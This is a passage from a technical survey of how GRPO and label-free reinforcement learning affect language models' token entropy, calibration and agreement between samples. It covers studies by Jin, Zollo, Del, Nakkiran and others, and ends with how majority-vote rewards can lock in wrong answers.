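Jin and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2, the value He and colleagues had used, and 0.3657, the model's token entropy before reinforcement learning, measured on its responses to 1,000 training questions.

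### Confidence in right and wrong responses

To measure confidence, Jin and colleagues took the average log-probability per token of each response:

$$\bar{\ell}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, a score of −0.1 means a typical token probability of 0.90.

Before training, correct responses generally scored higher than wrong ones. After GRPO, both scored higher and the gap between them had narrowed. Both effects were strongest with a coefficient of −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order. Jin and colleagues described this as "a potential correlation between miscalibration and entropy collapse".

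The experiment is better evidence than a correlation across existing models, because those models also differ in size, pretraining data and other ways that could affect both entropy and confidence. Here only the coefficient changed, and lowering entropy had the opposite effect to raising it. However, there was only one run per coefficient. If the coefficient made no difference, the four runs would still fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24, which is not very rare.

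Part of the result follows from the definitions, however. Token entropy is the expected value of $-\ln \pi$ for a token the model samples, so at a temperature of 1 the average score over all responses is roughly the negative of the token entropy. An entropy of 0.3657 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.69, and an entropy of 0.018 to 0.98. A bonus that keeps entropy up has to keep this score down, so the ordering of overall confidence largely restates the ordering of entropy. The narrowing gap is more informative, because the definitions do not determine how the change divides between right and wrong responses.

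Even that gap is hard to interpret. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the differences between them shrink as they all approach it. Suppose two right responses score −0.2 and −0.4, and two wrong ones −0.6 and −0.8. If training divides every score by ten, the gap between the averages drops from 0.4 to 0.04, but both right responses still rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC remains 1. Jin and colleagues took the narrower gap as a sign of reduced discriminability. They showed the gap in plots of the score distributions, without an AUROC or an ECE, so the size of any loss in ranking is unknown.

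Token probability is also a different signal from agreement between samples, and Wang and colleagues had already found it less informative. Jin and colleagues measured variety in wording as the share of distinct sequences of one to five tokens, which closely followed entropy during training, with an average correlation of 0.87. They did not report how often the final answers of their 64 responses agreed. Variety in wording can grow while the answers become more uniform, as happened with ProRL and DAPO-32B.

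### Confidence in other models

Jin and colleagues ran the coefficient test on only one base model. Their revised version adds runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where GRPO again raised the scores of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. In these runs they changed entropy differently, by training only on responses with non-negative advantage or only on those with non-positive advantage. Training on the non-negative group lowered final entropy to 0.028, compared with 0.038 under ordinary GRPO, and narrowed the gap further. Training on the non-positive group raised entropy to 2.18 and left a wider gap than GRPO did. The link between entropy and the gap therefore does not depend on the entropy bonus.

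*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same pattern. GRPO improved accuracy but also pushed typical token probabilities towards 1, even in incorrect responses. The paper attributes this to clipping, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the practice of giving every token in a response the same advantage. Clipping and the penalty cannot be necessary for entropy to fall, because it also fell in Cui and colleagues' runs with neither in effect.

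A model can be badly overconfident without GRPO having caused it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on tasks where the model must make a decision. GRPO was about 3 per cent more accurate on average, but it left the base model's confidence almost unchanged, at near 1 for most predictions. Because the base model was already nearly certain, its confidence had little room to rise. Testing only after training would have made GRPO look responsible for confidence that was already there.

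### Accuracy without falling entropy

Jin and colleagues used the adaptive bonus to test whether accuracy can rise while entropy stays near its starting level. With the threshold at 0.3657, entropy dropped sharply, recovered, and then fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook plain GRPO, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

The table compares this run with others that used four updates per batch. The Entropy-Adv method adds an entropy term to the advantage. The entropy figures come from the end of training, while the scores come from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2025.

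| Training | Final token entropy (nats) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of five mathematics sets (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 (start) | 10.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.3657 | 0.309 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 6.3 |
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 11.8 |

Cui and colleagues' formula makes accuracy a function of entropy, so a model that ends near its starting entropy should gain little. Yet this one more than doubled its average score in mathematics. The early dip in entropy does not reconcile this result with the formula, because the gains remained after entropy recovered. Falling entropy usually accompanies improvement in ordinary GRPO, but improvement does not require it. Entropy-Adv reached the same average with almost no entropy left, so final entropy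 is a very weak indicator of accuracy in mathematics.

The results were different for programming. Although the model trained only on mathematics, plain GRPO raised its LiveCodeBench score by nearly 9 points, while the adaptive bonus raised it by less than 3. Across the training runs in the revised version, the rank correlation between entropy and LiveCodeBench accuracy was −0.89. This may be because the scores come from sampling at temperature 1, where a high-entropy model picks more unlikely tokens, and a single wrong token can break a program. A lower sampling temperature might narrow the difference.

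The correlation was 0.42 for AIME 2024 and 0.63 for IF-Eval, but these figures are not robust. The first version of the study used a different correlation measure and gave −0.23 for AIME 2024. The IF-Eval correlation was −0.83 on Llama, compared with 0.63 on Qwen, though the Llama figure comes from only six trained models. One therefore cannot predict how well a model will do on a new task from its entropy alone.

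### Falling entropy outside the training domain

Jin and colleagues also measured the model's entropy on the prompts. Response entropy can fall because the model has learned to write different, more predictable text. The prompts stay the same during training, so a fall in entropy there must come from a change in the network's predictions.

The training data contained only mathematics, but entropy fell on IF-Eval prompts as well as on AIME 2024 prompts, though by a smaller proportion. A positive entropy coefficient limited the fall. Prompt entropy would not work as a warning signal on its own, because its correlation with accuracy on the same prompt averaged only 0.15 across three mathematics benchmarks.

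The covariance analysis leaves such a carry-over unexplained. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, starts from the weights that contexts share. A language model turns each context $c$ into a vector of features $\phi(c)$, and a final layer, common to all contexts, turns those features into logits. Suppose the model sampled token $y$ in context $c'$ and received reward $r$. The resulting update to the final layer changes the logits in any other context $c$ by

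$$\Delta z(c) = \eta\, r\, \langle \phi(c), \phi(c') \rangle \,\bigl(e_y - \pi(\cdot \mid c')\bigr)$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for token $y$ and 0 for every other token. If the reward and the inner product are both positive, $y$ gets the largest increase of any token, even in an unrelated context. Such overlap is common. Tomihari measured the similarity of feature vectors from different samples, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and found averages of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

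Tomihari concludes that rewarded updates strengthen what the model already prefers and so raise its confidence generally, but the equation supports a narrower claim. Raising the probability of $y$ in another context sharpens the distribution there only if $y$ was already likely in that context, and a negative reward lowers the probability of $y$ instead. If every sample earned the same reward, the effects would cancel on average, because the expected value of $e_y$ is $\pi(\cdot \mid c')$. Still, the equation shows one way that training on solvable problems could make a model's predictions more certain on problems it always gets wrong.

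### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

Jin and colleagues found that the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training questions all influence how far entropy falls.

Their clipping results match Park and colleagues' theory. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 left a final entropy of 0.539, compared with 0.018 at the standard setting. Tightening the lower limit to 0.12 also left more entropy (0.047), while loosening it to 0.28 left the least of any clipping run (0.016). Without clipping, training remained stable, entropy ended at 0.067, and average mathematics accuracy was 45.0 per cent, the same as with the standard limits.

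When a trainer splits a batch and updates the weights several times, the later updates are off-policy, meaning that they use responses generated before the policy changed. Going from one update per batch to four reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 and raised the reward on the training questions by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by less than a point and average pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 per cent, which Jin and colleagues suspected was due to overfitting.

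In the revised version, they repeated the comparison with Clip-Higher, and more updates made entropy rise faster. Extra updates therefore amplify whichever trend the clipping limits set. Extra updates also change the weights more times for the same number of batches, so the mismatch between old and new policies may not explain the whole result. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw almost the same collapse with one update as with eight, since the higher learning rate in their one-update run could make up for having fewer updates.

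Jin and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data by sorting the questions into 1,000 clusters of similar ones and keeping only the largest clusters. The clustered sets gave lower final entropy than random selections of equal size at four of five sizes, usually by a small margin. The number of questions had a larger effect, with final entropy at 0.024 for 616 clustered questions and 0.118 for the full set.

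Training on the 616 questions instead of the full set barely changed average accuracy in mathematics (45.1 per cent, compared with 44.1), but it lowered pass@64 from 74.4 to 69.6. Repetition is a likely cause. If every run lasted the 400 steps shown in the published charts, each question came up about 166 times in the small set and 6 in the full set.

### Updates from right and wrong responses

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. For a sampled token with advantage $A$, the gradient on the logit of token $v$ is

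$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} \approx \begin{cases} (1-\pi(v))\,A & \text{if } v \text{ was sampled} \\ -\pi(v)\,A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of all the others. The model samples likely tokens most often, so on this account positive updates concentrate the distribution and negative ones spread it out. *EAPO* (2026), which presents a training method for open-ended questions, cites earlier studies for the similar view that positive samples sharpen existing reasoning patterns and negative samples preserve diversity.

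The argument from sampling frequency is incomplete, because the effects on entropy cancel on average unless the advantage is related to the token's probability, as the analysis of entropy polarity showed. But the experiment gave a clear result. All the runs below used four updates per batch:

| Tokens used in training | Final token entropy (nats) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) | Average mathematics pass@64 (%) |
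|---|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Advantage of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Advantage of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| All except a few chosen by covariance (Clip-Cov) | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| All except a few random ones with positive advantage | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |

The sign of the advantage may not fully explain the difference in entropy. The probabilities of a right and a wrong response to a question add up to one, so raising the first and lowering the second are, on average, the same change. The difference must come from what this average leaves out, such as the small number of samples, the optimizer and clipping. In Park and colleagues' theory, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Only the upper limit takes effect when training on positive advantages, and only the lower limit when training on negative ones.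 Repeating the comparison with one update per batch would remove the effect of clipping.

The last two rows of the table concern Cui and colleagues' method. Clip-Cov preserved more entropy than dropping the same share of positive-advantage tokens at random, but the two were equally accurate. In the revised version of their paper, Jin and colleagues also checked the covariance formula directly in five kinds of run and found that the covariance correlated only weakly with the change in entropy from step to step. They suspected that the optimizer was the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and AdamW, the optimizer used, rescales them. The covariance could still explain the overall trend, since single steps are noisy, but the weak correlation contradicts the exact match that Cui and colleagues claimed.

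Jin and colleagues' proposed remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the training loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$. In the first version of the study, they tried two schedules for $\lambda$, both of which also applied it to tokens with zero advantage. One kept $\lambda$ at 0 for the first half of training and then raised it steadily to 1. The other raised it from 0 to 1 over the $E$ passes through the data, with $\lambda = (e-1)/(E-1)$ in pass $e$. In both, entropy rose at first and then declined as $\lambda$ grew, ending at 0.330 and 0.052 respectively.

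The schedules controlled entropy, but their mathematics averages of 44.9 and 45.1 per cent were about the same as GRPO's 45.0, and their LiveCodeBench scores of 4.9 and 6.9 per cent were below GRPO's 12.4. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) applies the idea to individual tokens, strengthening the reward for uncertain choices in successful responses and the penalty for confident choices in failed ones.

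The revised version of Jin and colleagues' study includes an entropy-guided form of the reweighting that adapts the weight during training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method held entropy steady at about 0.2, while GRPO with the same four updates per batch ended at 0.038. The method averaged 21.6 per cent accuracy in mathematics, and GRPO with four updates averaged 21.4 per cent. GRPO with one update per batch averaged 26.0 per cent and ended with an entropy of 0.136.

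## Tests of agreement between samples as a confidence score

Jin and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to its own responses, which leaves open whether repeated responses to one question still disagree more when the answer is wrong. The direct test is to sample a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. In one comparison on short factual questions, training left agreement's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones almost unchanged on average. Agreement also remains informative in models that reason at length, but at least one of them repeats the same wrong answers so consistently that eight samples seldom reveal the errors.

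### The same models before and after training

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each with GRPO and a plain correctness reward on 10,000 factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. They tested the models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions.

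For each question they drew 16 samples, grouped them by meaning, and turned the semantic entropy into a confidence score:

$$\hat{s}(q) = e^{-SE(q)}$$

The score is 1 when all samples agree, 0.5 for an even split between two meanings, and 1/16 when every sample means something different. A question counted as right if at least half of its samples were correct. The averages over the four datasets were:

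| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 41.6 → 44.9 | 0.747 → 0.767 | 0.173 → 0.186 | 0.569 → 0.622 |
| Qwen | 33.2 → 33.8 | 0.788 → 0.782 | 0.259 → 0.258 | 0.499 → 0.507 |
| Mistral | 42.9 → 44.3 | 0.743 → 0.748 | 0.201 → 0.206 | 0.576 → 0.599 |

Selective accuracy is a system's accuracy on the questions it accepts, averaged over every possible fraction of questions accepted. It rose for all three models, but partly because they answered more questions correctly, which would raise selective accuracy even if the confidence score were useless.

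AUROC rose in six of the 12 pairs of model and dataset and fell in the other six. Llama had both the largest rise and the largest fall. On HotpotQA, its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809 and its accuracy rose from 19 to 31 per cent. On NQ-Open, its accuracy hardly changed, but its AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696 and its calibration error rose from 0.119 to 0.169. Yu and colleagues also applied four other measures of agreement to the same samples, and average AUROC rose in eight of the 12 pairs of model and measure.

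Yu and colleagues point out that a correctness reward does not stop a model from repeating one wrong answer until it looks as certain as a right one. They propose a different reward to prevent this, but the models in the table, which are the baseline they set out to improve on, show little sign of the problem.

This is a mild test, however, because Qwen's accuracy changed by less than a point, so training may have altered the model too little to raise or lower agreement. The answers were also very short. After training, the prompt and all 16 samples together averaged 194 to 635 tokens per question, whereas a single response from DAPO-32B averaged about 5,000. Wu and colleagues measured large falls in answer entropy on long mathematical reasoning, and a result on trivia may not carry over to it.

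### Agreement in models that reason at length

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. For each question they drew one response at a temperature of 0.6 and 100 more at 0.7. The confidence score was the share of the 100 responses whose answer matched that of the first response.

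| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 100 samples that match | 0.836 | 0.090 |
| Predictor trained on questions with known answers | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.635 | 0.268 |

Agreement between samples ranked answers much better than the model's own probabilities did. It also outperformed a predictor trained on the model's internal state and correctness labels. Agreement was well calibrated in mathematics, with an expected calibration error of 0.037, but less so on factual questions, where the error was 0.144.

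With fewer samples, agreement loses its advantage over stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. With eight samples per question, the average AUROC in mathematics was 0.794 for agreement and 0.814 for stated confidence, which was averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer. Stated confidence also did better in the other sciences (0.783 to 0.755) and the humanities (0.726 to 0.713). Agreement did better on AIME (0.900 to 0.817), but that test has only 60 problems.

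The number of samples explains part of the difference between the two studies. Del and colleagues found that agreement in mathematics improved from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight, and might have improved further with 100. They also averaged several statements of confidence, which improves the score for stated confidence.

The studies also differ in which answer they score. Del and colleagues scored the majority answer, while Zollo and colleagues scored one particular response, which may be in the minority. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), on medical image questions, likewise scores the model's greedy answer by the share of samples that match it. Scoring one response makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose every question splits 7 to 3 between a right and a wrong answer, and the majority is right on 80 per cent of questions. Agreement on the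 majority answer is always 0.7, so its AUROC is 0.5. A single response scores 0.7 if it is in the majority and 0.3 otherwise. Since the majority is usually right, the AUROC is 0.77 for the same samples.

Neither study compared its models with the same models before training, so the results show how much signal remains but not how much training removed. Some of the models, including the DeepSeek ones, had also learned to reason by imitation.

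### Wrong answers on which the samples agree

The weakest result in Del and colleagues' mathematics tests came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did undergo verifiable-reward training. On GSM8K its agreement had an AUROC of 0.570 with two samples and only 0.597 with eight. If the samples were unanimous on every question it got right, an AUROC of 0.597 would mean that about 19 per cent of its wrong answers showed any disagreement at all. The other 81 per cent would have been unanimous. (A mistake in the answer key has the same effect, because a model that always gives the true answer then counts as consistently wrong.)

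Verifiable-reward training doesn't always lead to this. The other model trained that way, gpt-oss-20b, had an AUROC of 0.759 on the same problems, close to the 0.767 of DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained by imitation. Sampling settings may matter too, since gpt-oss-20b ran at temperature 1.0 and the other two at 0.6.

More samples cannot solve the problem of a shared error. Zollo and colleagues make this precise for any confidence score $C$. Let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be the probability that a new sample would give the same answer. Then

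$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

The left side is the calibration error at confidence $C$. The first term on the right is the error in estimating the model's consistency, which more sampling can reduce. The second is the gap between the model's consistency and its accuracy. If a model repeats a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, a perfect estimate of $S$ still gives that answer a confidence of 0.95.

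### What training causes and what it inherits

There is a theoretical reason to expect a correctness reward to widen that gap. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining removes mismatches between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to reach each answer. The pretraining loss favours accurate probabilities, so a model that gave its most common answer 70 per cent of the time on questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time could lower its loss by giving the answer less often.

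A correctness reward has a different optimum. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right on 70 per cent of some group of questions and B on the rest. If the model answers A with probability $s$, its expected reward is

$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. The best policy always answers A, so its samples always agree even though 30 per cent of its answers are wrong. The same reasoning applies to harder questions where the best available answer is right only 40 per cent of the time. A policy that fully maximised its reward would have an agreement of 1 on every question and an AUROC of 0.5. Real models have not reached that point: the answers of those that Wu and colleagues measured still varied.

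Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account in more than 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. When base models answered without reasoning first, agreement was nearly always well calibrated, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, models remained calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but not after further training with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. These results support the theory in general, but Direct Preference Optimization trains on preferences rather than an automatic check.

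In mathematics, step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident, because a model cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the others. Making the sampled answers agree more often would therefore improve calibration at first. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition problems.

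A trained model can also inherit overconfidence from its base model. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the base models were nearly certain of their decisions before training. In 64 samples per question on common-sense and content-moderation tasks, they produced essentially no responses that gave the decision a moderate probability. Training had no cautious responses to reward, so it could not have improved their calibration.

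Evidence from mathematics that training itself raises calibration error comes from a score that isn't based on agreement between samples. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict correctness from a model's internal state, then compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after GRPO. The ECE rose from 0.095 to 0.108 on AIME 2024 and from 0.155 to 0.195 on AIME 2025, and all of the error after training was overconfidence. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.132 to 0.203, but there the score was underconfident before training and more so afterward. Confidence measured by token probability rises more uniformly. Ma and colleagues saw the average for Qwen3-8B rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98 under GRPO. Neither result measures how often the model's final answers agreed.

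### Smaller gains from majority voting

Majority voting helps less once samples agree, but this does not necessarily mean that agreement no longer indicates whether an answer is right. Suppose that in a set of 100 questions, the right answer appears in 60 per cent of samples on 60 questions and never appears on the other 40. A single sample is right 36 per cent of the time, and a large vote is right on 60 questions, a gain of 24 points. If training raises the right answer's share on those 60 questions to 95 per cent, a single sample is right 57 per cent of the time. The vote is still right on 60 questions, so the gain shrinks to 3 points.

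This calculation does not depend on the 40 failed questions, so the gain from voting is 3 points whether the share of their leading wrong answer stays at 30 per cent or rises to 95 per cent. At 30 per cent, agreement separates right from wrong answers even better than before, but at 95 per cent it is useless. Voting can also remain useful while its advantage over single samples narrows. *DeepSeekMath* reported higher majority-vote accuracy after reinforcement learning, and the weak majorities that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models leave room for single-sample accuracy to catch up with majority-vote accuracy.

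### Answering selectively at a fixed threshold

A threshold chosen before training may stop working afterwards, even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose a system draws ten samples for each of 1,000 questions and answers only if at least eight agree. The table groups the system's majority answers by how many samples agreed, using invented but plausible numbers.

| | Right answers: 10 agree / 8–9 / fewer | Wrong answers: 10 agree / 8–9 / fewer | AUROC | Accepted at 8 or more (error rate) | Accepted at 10 only (error rate) |
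|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 / 150 / 200 | 10 / 40 / 450 | 0.759 | 350 (14%) | 160 (6%) |
| After, signal survives | 560 / 90 / 50 | 90 / 90 / 120 | 0.765 | 830 (22%) | 650 (14%) |
| After, signal lost | 630 / 70 / 0 | 270 / 30 / 0 | 0.500 | 1,000 (30%) | 900 (30%) |

The model in the second row is better by the usual measures, with 700 questions right instead of 500 and a slightly higher AUROC. But the error rate among accepted answers has risen from 14 to 22 per cent, because both right and wrong answers now pass the threshold more often. Someone who kept the same rule would release 180 wrong answers instead of 50.

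Requiring all ten of the trained model's samples to agree brings the error rate back to 14 per cent and still accepts 650 questions, so the trained model is the better choice for a user who resets the threshold. Resetting it requires a set of questions with known answers. No rule based on ten samples is stricter than unanimity, so the trained model cannot get below 14 per cent by this method, whereas the untrained model could reach 6 per cent by answering only 160 questions.

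In the third row no threshold helps. The system accepts almost everything, and its error rate is that of the model as a whole.

### More samples or a higher temperature

Ten samples can be unanimous on each of two questions even when more samples would reveal a difference in agreement. For example, suppose each question has only two possible answers, and the right answer leads by odds of 7 to 1 on the first while the wrong answer leads by 3 to 1 on the second. If training acts like halving the temperature, it squares these odds to 49 to 1 and 9 to 1, and a second halving squares them again. The last two columns give the chance that the first question shows higher agreement, counting ties as half.

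| Probability of the leading answer (right / wrong) | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 / 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.9996 / 0.988 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The first squaring shows that a model's answers can become much more uniform with almost no loss in AUROC. After the second squaring, ten samples are nearly useless because both questions usually produce unanimous answers. A hundred samples restore most of the signal but take ten times as much compute, which is a lot for models that reason at length. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

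Doubling the sampling temperature reverses one squaring, which moves the model from the third row to the second and raises the ten-sample figure from 0.56 to 0.75 without extra samples. It does not help a model already in the second row, because the larger gap between the questions is offset by more random variation. If training has made the wrong answer as dominant as the right one, both questions look the same at any temperature.

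Real responses contain thousands of random choices, so a higher temperature also introduces new reasoning mistakes and can lower accuracy, as Zhou and Li found. A system can avoid this loss of accuracy by answering with a low-temperature response and using hotter samples only to check it, as Zollo and colleagues' method does. They tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the checking samples and found no significant difference, although a slightly higher setting seemed to help. The range is narrow, and they tested a calibration method built on agreement, not the raw agreement score.

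That method reduces sampling by training a small predictor of whether responses will agree. The predictor learns from a few responses to each of a set of questions without known answers. After training, the system needs only one response per question. With five responses per training question, the predictor's AUROC averaged 0.708, which is better than token probability but well short of the 0.836 from 100 samples. The predictor also inherits any tendency of the responses to agree on wrong answers, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge.

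Asking the model how confident it is improves the score more than drawing extra samples does, and takes less compute. Del and colleagues averaged agreement and stated confidence with equal weights. In mathematics, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, higher than either score alone reached with eight. The gain depends on both scores being informative. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, the combination reached 0.780 with eight samples, while stated confidence alone reached 0.777. The samples were nearly unanimous, so their agreement added almost nothing.

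### Reworded questions and other models

Rewording a question may reduce agreement on a wrong answer that depends on the phrasing. If a model misreads "15 miles before the end" as "15 miles from the start", repeated samples may all contain the mistake, while a paraphrase might avoid it. Rewording doesn't help when the error comes from a false belief or a faulty method, which don't depend on the wording. A careless paraphrase can also change the correct answer and create unwarranted disagreement. Yu and colleagues, Zollo and colleagues, and Del and colleagues measure agreement by repeating the same question, so their experiments don't measure how much rewording would help.

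Training could weaken this check too. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models to give equivalent answers to equivalent questions. It adds that the training must keep an ordinary objective alongside consistency, because a model could otherwise achieve consistency trivially. This consistency is desirable in itself, but if a model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, rewording the question will not reveal the error.

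Samples from a second model can expose errors that all the first model's samples share. Suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of questions, and each gives the same answer every time it is sampled, so agreement within either model doesn't help identify its errors. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 9 per cent. If their answers match on a tenth of the questions both get wrong, a system that answers only when the models agree will answer about 50 per cent of questions, and about 2 per cent of those answers will be wrong.

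Assuming that the two models' errors are independent is optimistic. If both models are wrong on 25 per cent of questions instead of 9, and give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the system accepts 80 per cent of questions with an error rate of 19 per cent. That is still better than 30 per cent, but it requires two models and still accepts most of the questions that both get wrong.

A model's earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, may share many of its errors because both learned from the same pretraining data. This could limit the earlier version's value as a check on the model's answers, even though it predates any concentration caused by reinforcement learning. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence scores derived from a paired base model were poorly calibrated.

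## Training on agreement itself: majority votes as the reward

When the reward comes from an answer key, agreement between samples rises only as a side effect. Some methods reward agreement or low entropy directly, because they train on questions without known answers. Accuracy often improves at first, but in long runs the samples can end up agreeing on wrong answers to almost every question.

### Rewards without an answer key

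*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on, but without their answers. The trainer samples a group of responses to each question, treats the most common final answer as the label, and rewards every response that matches it. If response $i$ ends in the answer $a_i$, and $p(a)$ is the share of samples that end in $a$, then

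$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \arg\max_a p(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rest is ordinary GRPO. If the same samples vote and receive rewards, the average reward on a question is $\max_a p(a)$, which is the agreement $A(q)$. Training therefore maximises the confidence score itself.

RENT (reinforcement learning via entropy minimization) rewards low token entropy instead. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, define the reward for a response $o$ as

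$$r(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t H_t$$

where $H_t$ is again the next-token entropy. This reward doesn't need a final answer that can be counted, so it also applies to free-form text.

### Why accuracy rises at first

A majority vote is a good label when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If there are $K$ possible answers and the right one leads every other by at least $\Delta$ in probability, a vote among $G$ samples fails with probability at most

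$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With three possible answers, 256 samples and a 20-point lead for the most likely answer, the majority vote picks a different answer at most 1.2 per cent of the time. If the most likely answer is wrong, the vote is therefore wrong at least 98.8 per cent of the time. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from sampling noise, since more samples reduce only the noise.

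Some of the early improvement comes from learning the expected answer format. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 83 problems from the American AMC competitions and raised its accuracy from 46.6 to 60.5 per cent. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 57.0. Formatting explains less of the gain on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent with RENT, compared with 13.9 with the format reward and 17.2 with TTRL. The gap between RENT and TTRL is only about three of the 30 problems.

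Majority-vote training can even beat the vote it started from. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Skywork-OR1, report such a case in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Voting over 1,024 samples gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an accuracy of 50.8 per cent. After TTRL, its single responses averaged 68.1 per cent. (They name the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1 appears to be *TTRL*'s score on AMC, which is easier.)

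Rewarding the majority answer to a question cannot overturn a stable wrong majority on that question, so improvements of this size must come from formatting or from training on other questions. He et al. found evidence that training on other questions can help. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and the answers to two problems not used in training changed from wrong to right.

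### How a wrong majority takes over

He and colleagues derive the effect of a majority reward from the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference policy. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the policy that maximises this objective gives it

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. The new policy then becomes the reference for the next round.

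Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.55, the right one has 0.45, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e$, or about 2.72.

| Round | Wrong answer, majority reward | Wrong answer, correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

After three rounds, agreement in a large sample is 0.96 on the wrong answer with the majority reward and 0.94 on the right answer with the correctness reward. A user who cannot check the answer could hardly tell the two samples apart.

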